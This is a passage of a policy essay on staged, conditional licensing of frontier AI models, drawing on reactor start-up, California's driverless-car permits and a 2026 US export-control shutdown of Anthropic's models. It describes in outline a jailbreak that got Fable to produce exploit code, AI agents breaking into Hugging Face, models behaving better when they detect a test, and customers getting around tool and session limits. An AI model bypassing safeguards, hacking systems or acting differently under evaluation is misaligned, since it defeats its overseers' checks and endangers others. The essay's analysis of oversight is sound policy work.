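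AI models have no such physical protection. Users may share ways to get around safeguards, so problems spread faster than the user base grows. An AI agent might find a password and use it to enter systems it was never meant to access. A 5% limit offers little protection if the model or its users can exceed it without the developer noticing.

The NRC also said Chernobyl was different because the reactor had been running at full power before the test, so it was full of fission products even though its power was low. Similarly, a model moved back to a stage with 400 users after a year with 100 million is more dangerous than one that never had more than 400. The developer of a hosted model can remove a tool or block an account within minutes, much as Vogtle 3 went from 45% power to zero. But this does not erase the attack code users have saved, the methods they have published, or the smaller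 models others have trained on the model's answers. Customers may also have reorganised their work around the model.

### A five-stage schedule for AI

Proposals for AI licensing already include parts of this idea. Salvador's scheme uses capability forecasts, which are similar to the predictions that operators check as they start a reactor. Altman's case for releasing models gradually resembles the gradual increase in a reactor's power, but he did not tie it to a regulator's hold points. Carpenter and Ezell's objections to an "FDA for AI" also apply here.

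The schedule below applies the reactor sequence to Heron, Northfield's hypothetical model for finding security flaws. Its numbers are only illustrations.

| Stage | Limits | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sealed tests | Northfield's own testers, with no internet connection | Outside experts with an employee's access fail to copy the weights, and a surprise drill stops every running copy within 10 minutes |
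| 2. Answers only | 20 vetted organisations, 10,000 requests a day and no tools | Over 30 days, hired attackers get working attack code in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts, and monitoring catches 95% of planted misuse |
| 3. Supervised tools | 400 organisations and two million requests a day, with a person approving each action | Over 60 days, Heron never acts outside a customer's own systems, and fewer than 1 in 10,000 approved repairs causes a serious fault |
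| 4. Limited autonomy | The same organisations, with up to eight hours of unsupervised work in copies of their systems | Over 30 days, every surprise order to stop works within a minute, and Heron uses none of the passwords that testers leave within its reach |
| 5. General service | Any customer who proves their identity, with the weights still closed | To stay at this stage, Heron must pass the earlier tests again every three months |

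The regulator would decide at every hold point for the first model. If Heron caused a serious incident, Northfield would return it to the previous stage within an hour and investigate afterwards. The limits for stopping would be written down before the test began, as in the operators' procedures at Seabrook, but someone outside Northfield would have the power to enforce them.

Later models could move through the stages faster. The *AP1000 Design Control Document* lists several tests that only the first plant, or the first three, must perform. Because the design is standard, the owner of a later plant can skip these tests if it can justify applying the earlier results. Northfield might similarly reuse Heron's results for a lightly updated version. Reusing them for a newly trained model would be harder to justify, because that model may differ from Heron far more than one AP1000 differs from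 another.

### Where the schedule breaks

A reactor at 5% power contains a smaller amount of dangerous material than one at full power, but Heron has the same weights in stage 1 as in stage 5. If someone steals them during the sealed tests, the thief gets the whole model without the filters, logs and limits on use, and the hazard to the public could rise from almost nothing to its maximum within hours.

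The NRC relaxes its requirements for off-site emergency planning at low power, but a plant must meet the same security requirements before a low-power licence as before a full-power one. Northfield should likewise protect the weights fully before the first stage. Publishing the weights cannot be a sixth stage, because a developer could not undo the release and return to stage 5 after a bad result.

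Carefully chosen users can also cause serious harm. One employee at one of the 20 organisations in stage 2 might have the skill and motive to use Heron's answers to build a worm. Limiting the number of users makes this less likely but would not reduce the damage if it happened. For a model that could help make a pathogen, even this limited release may be too risky, and the regulator should decide from sealed tests alone.

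The pass criteria are much weaker than a reactor's. Reactor operators compare a control rod's strength with a value calculated from well-tested physics, but nobody can derive an acceptable success rate for Heron's attackers in the same way. Even a limit of one success per 1,000 attempts may be too loose, because a determined criminal might make 5,000. The result also depends on how skilled the hired attackers are, and a model might behave better when it detects a test.

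Staging also takes up a larger share of an AI model's life than of a reactor's. Vogtle 3 took a little over nine months to go from the start of fuel loading to commercial service, which is about 2% of the period covered by its licence, which lasts until 2062. For a model that lasts a year, 2% would be about a week, but Heron's schedule takes at least four months from stage 2 to stage 5, not counting the sealed tests or the regulator's reviews.

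## What have staged permits for driverless cars shown?

California's staged permits have let the state take driverless cars off the road within days or weeks of a dangerous incident. They have done less to show that a car is safe before it carries the public. Driverless cars are a closer precedent for frontier models than drugs or reactors because they also run on AI that the developer keeps updating.

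### California's permit ladder

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three kinds of permit. A company tests its cars with a trained driver at the wheel, then without one, and can then apply for commercial deployment. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* covers testing, and California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* covers deployment. The main requirements for ordinary cars are:

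| Permit | What the company must show | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Tests in controlled conditions that imitate the intended roads, a safety case, and $5 million of insurance or its equivalent | Two years, renewable |
| Testing without a driver | 50,000 miles with a safety driver, a safety case, and records of crashes, system failures and hard braking | Two years, renewable |
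| Commercial deployment | 50,000 miles without a driver, a safety case, and records of crashes, hard braking and cars that got stuck | No end date |

A safety case is a document that explains how the car works and gives evidence that it is safe. According to the law firm Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026), the safety case must address at least 14 areas, and the DMV may ask outside experts to help assess it. Before allowing deployment, the DMV must be satisfied that the car does not pose an "unreasonable risk", a term the rules do not define.

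Each permit applies only to certain places, types of road, speeds, weather and hours. The company must certify that its cars are designed so that they cannot drive themselves outside those conditions. For example, General Motors' subsidiary Cruise received a deployment permit in 2021 for parts of San Francisco. Its cars could drive only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour, and in nothing worse than light rain or fog.

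In California, a company needs fresh approval for seven kinds of change, such as adding a new area or type of road, or raising the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. For these changes, it normally has to drive another 25,000 test miles and update its safety case. A new version of the driving software is not one of the seven, so the approval applies more to the conditions in which a car drives than to the exact product. The company doesn't have to apply for every software update, but it may have driven its test miles with software that it no longer uses.

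Companies cannot charge fares during DMV testing. To carry paying passengers, they also need a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates taxi-like services and has its own stages, starting with a pilot programme in which rides are free. In August 2023, the CPUC authorised Cruise and Waymo to run driverless services in San Francisco, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*. The city had asked the commission to set safety requirements before allowing the expansion, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

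### What 50,000 miles can show

The mileage requirement is a weak test of safety because serious crashes are rare. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, and a driverless car has twice as many. Over 50,000 miles, the car would average 0.4 injury crashes, so it would have about a 67% chance of finishing without any. Miles driven with a safety driver are even weaker evidence, because the driver prevents some crashes.

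Strong evidence about injuries comes only after millions of miles of driving, which in practice means after commercial deployment. Until then, records of hard braking and system failures help fill the gap, much as surrogate endpoints do in drug trials.

### The Cruise suspension

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and she fell into the path of a Cruise car. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, and travelled about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

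Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the order, the video that officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not tell them that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the second movement from another agency, which Bloomberg News identifies as the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The DMV received the full video on 13 October.

On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing with immediate effect. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The suspension came 22 days after the crash, but only 11 days after the DMV got the full video.

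Cruise said it had shown officials the whole video several times at the meeting, and the DMV stood by its order. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that employees had tried to play the full video, but that a poor internet connection may have stopped officials from seeing all of it. If the firm is right, Cruise may not have hidden the video. But nobody from the company told officials about the dragging, which was the most important fact about the crash.

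According to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), Cruise could still test with a safety driver, so the suspension returned it to the first permit stage. The suspension had no set length. Days later, Cruise grounded its driverless cars everywhere, Hull and Welch reported in *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles* (2023). Cruise's chief executive resigned in November, and the company recalled 950 cars to change their software.

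Cruise later paid $112,500 in a settlement with the CPUC, $1.5 million to NHTSA and a $500,000 federal criminal fine for a false report about the crash. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had regained its driverless permits in California. GM cited growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the suspension was not the only cause. But the suspension did far more damage than the penalties, which totaled about $2.1 million, while GM had spent more than $10 billion on the business.

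The current rules would not fully solve the problem of missing evidence. Each car must record sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, but the rules set no minimum for the time afterwards, when the Cruise car dragged the pedestrian. However, the DMV can ask for more video and can suspend a permit immediately if the company misrepresents safety information.

### Smaller penalties

The DMV had already tried a milder response to Cruise. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the company agreed to the department's request to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

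The DMV now has an explicit power to order such limits. Under the deployment rules, the California DMV may restrict a permit when the problem does not call for full suspension or revocation. It can:

- reduce the number of cars
- shrink the area, or exclude certain types of road or weather
- cut the hours of operation
- require a safety driver or support worker in the car.

These rules have been in force since 28 April 2026, according to the California DMV, although its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says some provisions would start later. They may not last in their present form. Covington reports that a truckers' union has vowed to sue and that some state and federal politicians have promised to overturn them.

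The DMV normally has to give 30 days' notice of a restriction, but it can act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard". The company then has five days to ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime, whereas the drug Makena stayed approved until its proceedings ended. To get the restriction lifted, the company has to show the DMV how it has fixed the problem.

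Partial penalties also make it easier for a regulator to act. Officials might hesitate to suspend a whole service over one type of failure, because a suspension strands passengers and may remove cars that are mostly safer than human drivers.

### Waymo and the freeways

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Its cars had trouble with construction zones before the state stepped in. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company paused freeway rides in May 2026, then filed a federal recall saying its cars had entered closed work zones more than a dozen times. It resumed the rides later that year.

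On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November. The department said the entries had continued despite earlier corrections and restrictions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions.

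The restriction applies to both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Waymo is therefore back at the first permit stage on freeways, where it can test only with a trained specialist in the car, but it still runs its full commercial service on city streets. Fortune reported on 18 November that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week.

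Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides outside California, beyond the DMV's authority. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists Phoenix, Miami and Austin as the other areas with freeway service. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. The DMV gave no timetable and had apparently not lifted the restriction by early December.

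### Can a safer car still deserve a ban?

Waymo reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the areas where it operates. It estimates the human crash rate mainly from police records. Waymo has an interest in the result, but it must report its crashes to NHTSA, which publishes the data, so outsiders can check much of the analysis.

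This record is compatible with the freeway ban. Public freeway rides started only in November 2025 and stopped for a while in 2026, so city streets probably account for most of the 270 million miles. Suppose freeways would normally produce 2% of the injury crashes. If Waymo were no safer than human drivers there but had 82% fewer injury crashes elsewhere, it would still have about 80% fewer overall.

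The injury figures also leave out near misses, such as when a car drives into a closed lane and road workers have to jump out of the way. The DMV was right to act on repeated near misses, since the injury data would have changed only after people got hurt. The freeway ban was also proportionate, because it removed the service that was failing and kept the one with the good record.

### What made enforcement workable

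The DMV could enforce its permits because it knew which cars were operating and where, people could see when they went wrong, and the companies could take them off the road. A general-purpose AI model has only some of these advantages:

| What helped the DMV | Driverless cars | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known fleet | Companies identify each test car and report each deployed car's miles | The developer knows where the model runs, but may not know who is using it | Nobody knows how many copies exist |
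| A defined area | The company can keep its cars off freeways | The developer can remove tools, but cannot easily confine the model to one purpose | Users choose the purpose |
| Visible incidents | Police, passengers and bystanders can see them | The developer sees requests, but rarely what users do with the answers | The developer sees neither |
| A removable permission | The company can take every car out of service | The developer can shut the service down | The developer cannot recall the copies |

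A hosted model's biggest weakness is that it has no defined area in which to operate. A driverless car can compare its location with a map, but a filter has to guess a user's purpose from text. A bank employee looking for a flaw in the bank's software and a thief planning to exploit it may send the same request. The DMV's partial penalties would therefore be hard to copy for a model if the harm depends on the user's intent.

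Incidents involving a model are also harder to spot than those involving a driverless car. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. If a criminal uses a model to write an attack, the victim can't see that a model was involved, and the developer may never hear about the attack even though it can see the criminal's requests. Even with cars, regulators can miss what happened. The DMV did not learn that a Cruise car had dragged someone along a busy city street until another agency mentioned it.

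Regulators would also find it harder to judge a model's incident record. Waymo can divide its injury crashes by the miles its cars have driven and compare that rate with the rate for human drivers. An AI developer can count requests, but it will miss many of the harms, and a request for attack code carries much more risk than a request for a recipe. If a model had ten reported incidents in a month, the regulator might not know whether that was good or bad.

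## What happened when the US government restricted frontier models in 2026?

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models three days after their release. Both were back within three weeks, after Anthropic added a safeguard and made promises to the government. Meanwhile, OpenAI held back its next model at the government's request. Without published rules, officials ended up limiting who could use the models, setting conditions for wider access and reserving the right to change their minds, although nobody had planned this as a conditional approval.

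### From release to shutdown

The government was already testing frontier models by agreement with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI had taken part since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, President Trump gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review programme. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later, before the programme existed.

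Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, who use it to find and repair security flaws. The safeguards on Fable, the version meant for the public, include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set these to block many harmless requests too, so that a trick that barely got past them would usually unlock something harmless.

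Amazon researchers soon found a way to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the administration, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Officials consulted the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof" of a problem. They urged Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information and made no commitment, according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026).

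At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He told the company that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He also threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order took effect immediately and applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees.

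Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. A limit on who may use a hosted model works only if the developer can tell which users are allowed.

### How serious was the flaw?

In his letter, Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that he said such assessments came from another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

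Anthropic gave a much fuller account, though it had an obvious interest in the outcome. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, the company said it had received only verbal evidence. In later tests, it found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

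If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable did little to stop people from using this technique. But officials could still have had good reason to worry, because Fable has the same hacking skills as Mythos behind its filters, and if one trick worked within three days, a more powerful one might follow. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. The two sides had no agreed way to judge what this narrow bypass implied about the safeguards as a whole.

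Anthropic, the US and UK governments and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before release, but this had not prevented the problem. The model then went straight from these testers to a service that, by Anthropic's account, reached hundreds of millions of people. Releasing it first to a few hundred organisations might have exposed the same weakness while few people relied on the model. Amazon, already a Glasswing partner, would have been an obvious choice.

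Anthropic has since proposed a scale for judging jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on four questions:

- How much does it add to what attackers can do with existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little work does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can people find or obtain it?

A regulator could use a scale like this to state in advance which findings would lead to a fix, a restriction or a shutdown. If Anthropic's account is right, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first question, but the company would be a poor choice to do the scoring alone.

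### How access returned

| Model | Planned access | Government action | Access in the meantime | Wider access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Trusted partners from 9 June | Licence requirement on 12 June | None for two weeks | Selected US organisations from 26 June |
| Fable 5 | Public from 9 June | Licence requirement on 12 June | None | Public from 1 July |
| GPT-5.6 | Public from 26 June | Request to limit the launch | A small group of partners | Cleared by 8 July |

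On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" now allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos. He attached a list of organisations that no longer needed a licence, and also exempted the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. This fixed the nationality problem, because Anthropic could check whether a user belonged to a named organisation.

Mythos therefore came back before Fable, although Mythos has weaker safeguards. This sequence makes sense if officials saw careful selection of users as a substitute for technical protections. Fable was open to anyone, so its return depended more on its filters.

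OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on the same day. The company said it was starting, at the government's request, with a small group of partners whose participation it had "shared with the government". TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* cites a report in The Information that the administration would approve customers case by case. That would give the government much more power than just receiving a list of partners, because it could reject some of them.

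OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news", and the company said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. It argued that the delay kept the best tools from users, including people defending computer networks. OpenAI agreed to the limited launch anyway because it thought this was the best route to a broad release. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the broad release "the green light".

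Lutnick lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. He wrote publicly that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to.

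It is unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as an export. But someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer, not the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The essay argues that this reply is weak, because the rules on releases to foreign nationals exempt finished software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

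The order also cited a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but its restrictions applied to all foreign nationals. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) still considered the legal authority plausible. The start-up Legion LegalTech sued the government in late June, about a week before Lutnick lifted the controls.

Critics saw the export controls as a reversal of the promise in Executive Order 14409 not to create mandatory licensing. The controls didn't contradict the order's wording, because the White House had limited that promise to one section and elsewhere preserved departments' existing powers. But they made the promise much less valuable. A developer could still decline the voluntary review, but it now had to consider what the Commerce Department might do next. Kessler told Congress that companies knew BIS had "tools at our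 disposal" if they did not follow the order's process.

### What Anthropic promised

Frenkel and Swanson of The New York Times saw the 30 June letter and report three commitments. The table shows how far an outsider could check each one.

| Commitment | What would count as a breach? | Who could detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Proactively find and fix security risks | Unclear without a standard for how quickly or how well | Anthropic, and government testers to some extent |
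| Work with the government on protocols and standards | Refusing to take part | Both sides |
| Report malicious activity | Failing to report activity that Anthropic had seen | Mainly Anthropic |

The technical fix was easier to verify. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, and it says the responses that still get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If they thought that of the old safeguards, it is even less clear why the government considered a shutdown necessary.

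Anthropic also announced commitments, some of them more specific. It promised to give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and to provide staff to help with testing. It also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to set aside computing power for joint research. The government can easily tell whether it has received a model or computing power, but not whether Anthropic has noticed an attack and failed to report it, even though the company retains Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse.

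Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or if "circumstances change". The second ground weakens the first, because Anthropic could keep every commitment and still lose access to its market. By contrast, the company in the hypothetical Northfield licence knows which study it must complete and when its permission ends. Bove (2026) described the result as a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

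### What the shutdown cost

The public lost Fable for 19 days, or about 4% to 6% of the life of a model that lasts 10 to 15 months. Access returned sooner than in the drug and driverless car cases, but the shutdown came with almost no warning. Officials had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic before the order, while businesses using the model learned of it as it took effect. Glasswing partners also lost a tool for repairing security flaws, at least for two weeks.

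Users still faced some disruption after Fable returned. The new classifier blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and Anthropic sent those requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

The shutdown also gave foreign customers a reason to consider other suppliers. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised the government's willingness to "arbitrarily and abruptly" cut off foreign access to the best American models, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) suggested that the shutdown could help Chinese developers.

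Nobody can compare these losses with the harm prevented, because the government has not said what it thought would happen if Fable stayed online. Anthropic said on 12 June that it knew of no concerning jailbreak that had led to harm, but this is not very reassuring because Fable had been in use for only three days.

### A secret framework and a public accord

The administration finished its voluntary review framework at the start of August but would not reveal its contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials also declined to say who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to Washington on 4 August to review it. Two days later, Fortune reported that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement, but that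 smaller AI labs were unhappy that the rules would stay private.

The government has a reasonable case for keeping some of the framework secret. The executive order called for classified tests of hacking skill, and publishing them could help developers train models to pass or show attackers what to try. But the government could publish the deadlines, the grounds for refusing a release and the way to appeal without revealing any test questions. A small developer needs to know these things before it spends money on a model that might fall under the framework.

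On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to a separate accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised to maintain internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) and prevent the models from hacking other systems. They also promised to hire independent auditors and have a committee of each company's board review the results, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

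The accord followed a series of AI hacking incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. He planned to name an overseer for the accord and a committee of about ten people, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The signatories left open the possibility of turning the commitments into law. One signatory, Amodei, said ways to address the technology's risks were "still under discussion".

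An outside audit could provide some of the evidence that a conditional approval needs. But the reported terms do not require a company to get a good audit before it releases a model, or to withdraw a model after a bad one. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. As a result, when a developer releases a new frontier model, the public cannot tell whether officials reviewed it, asked for changes or never saw it, unless the company or the government says so. OpenAI disclosed the request about GPT-5.6, but another company could agree to a similar request quietly.

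### Security or retaliation?

The administration presented the June order as a response to Anthropic's behaviour. One senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another called export controls "a last resort" (IAPP, an association of privacy professionals). David Sacks, formerly the White House's leading AI adviser, supported the order and called the problem serious but easy to resolve.

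Others suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Anthropic had sued. Just Security noted that nobody had explained why the government singled out Anthropic's models, which led some people to speculate that the company was a target.

The Center for American Progress makes a broader argument about unchecked presidential power. Conner, who wrote its analysis and the October article, imagines a president secretly giving one political party early access to a model and denying it to the other. A president could also delay a company's release while clearing a competitor in which his family had invested. Both examples are hypothetical, but they would be hard to detect under secret rules. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration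 might have done the same. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure and court review.

The known facts fit both explanations. Amazon's researchers bypassed the safeguards, and officials asked Anthropic to act before ordering it to. They also restricted OpenAI, which was not in the same dispute with the Pentagon, and lifted the controls on Anthropic fairly quickly. But they gave no written explanation, issued an order much broader than the rule it cited, and acted over a technique that Anthropic says also worked on its competitors' models. Anthropic received an order and OpenAI only a request, but this is weak evidence of bias because GPT-5.6 was not yet on sale and OpenAI agreed to wait.

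On 18 June, a bipartisan group of four House members wrote to Lutnick (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026) to ask whether the department had tested all models against the same standard, and to request the results. The answers would help most in judging whether the motive was retaliation or security. If competing models failed the same test and stayed on sale, the case for retaliation would be much stronger. If Fable gave attackers something that the others did not, the security explanation would be more convincing, and Anthropic's published account would be wrong on its most important point.

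## How should access to a model be limited and then widened?

A regulator should choose limits that match how a model could cause harm, and widen access only as fast as the evidence justifies. Developers have tried most of the possible limits since 2019, mostly voluntarily.

### What each limit does

When a user sends a request to a hosted model, the developer's server identifies the account, looks up what the account is allowed to do and counts the request against any cap. A classifier then checks the subject of the request. If the request passes, the model answers, and another classifier may check the answer before the user sees it. The developer can adjust these checks for one account without changing the model's weights.

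| Limit | How the developer applies it | Hazard it reduces | Hazard it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted users | Opens the model only to approved accounts | Misuse by strangers | Dishonest employees and stolen logins |
| Identity checks | Ties each account to an official document or a registered company | Banned users who return under new names | First offenders and borrowed identities |
| Volume caps | Refuses requests above a set number | Mass scams, and copying the model by training on its answers | Harm that takes only a few answers |
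| Blocked subjects | Runs classifiers on requests and answers | Plain requests for dangerous help | Disguised requests and jailbreaks |
| Restricted tools | Withholds web access or the ability to run code | Direct action on other systems | Tools that customers connect themselves |
| Restricted autonomy | Stops the model after a set time, or asks a person to approve each action | Long chains of unnoticed errors | Fast mistakes, and people who approve everything |
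| Regional limits | Checks billing addresses and network locations | Use by hostile states | Disguised locations, and attacks that cross borders |

Request caps depend on identity checks, which make fake accounts harder to get. Under a cap of 1,000 requests a day per account, someone with 200 fake accounts can still send 200,000. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the checks for security professionals who want fewer blocks on their work. An individual needs a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and an organisation has to give its registration number. Photo ID doesn't show what its owner intends to do, so for riskier work the company also asks for evidence such as professional accreditation or past test reports.

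When customers use a model through an API, restrictions on its tools and autonomy are weaker than they look. The model only writes a request to use a tool, and the customer's software carries it out. If the developer withholds its web browser, the customer can connect another. A customer can also get around an eight-hour session limit by starting a new session with notes from the last one.

To control what the model can reach, the developer has to keep it inside a finished product. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how the company did this with Claude Security. A business customer selects some of its code, Mythos scans it, and the customer receives a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer can't ask Mythos to write an attack, and a person must approve every fix. This blocks the easiest way to misuse the model.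 But the list could still help an attacker, because a flaw in shared open-source code also exists in everyone else's copy.

Blocking a subject often blocks many harmless questions too. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked and passed to a weaker model, because its tests suggested that Fable could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a retrained classifier later cut diverted requests by about 85%. The company still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, which left Fable unusable for professional drug research. It argued that perfecting the classifier first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Starting with a broad block and narrowing it was sensible, but the 85% figure only shows that users are diverted less often. To judge safety, a regulator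 would also need to know how many more dangerous requests now reach Fable.

### Staged releases since GPT-2

In 2019, OpenAI made the best-known early attempt at a staged release with GPT-2, a text-writing model. It worried that people would use the model for fake news and spam, so in February it published only the smallest of four versions, with about 124 million weights. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. OpenAI said then that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

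Each stage of GPT-2's release gave everyone a stronger model, whereas today's programmes mostly give more people access to the same model. OpenAI couldn't have reversed any of the stages, because it published the weights. By the time it released the full version, two other researchers had trained and published a model of the same size.

Anthropic took a different approach with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company therefore gave it to organisations that maintain critical software and offered them up to $100 million in free use. It then widened access to Mythos and its successors in stages, apart from the government's shutdown in June:

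| Date in 2026 | Who gained access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | The public, through Fable 5 and its filters |
| 21 August | Business customers, through Claude Security |
| 6 October | Security professionals who pass a check, in three tiers |

The June expansion brought in companies that run power, water, healthcare and communications, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the decision followed several weeks of work with partners, software maintainers and the US government. The company did not tie any of these steps to a test result announced in advance, so an outsider couldn't have predicted when the next group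 would get access.

The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, keep the split between a filtered public model and a restricted one. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The three tiers for cybersecurity are:

| Tier | Permitted work | Approved users | Target for a decision |
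|---|---|---|---|
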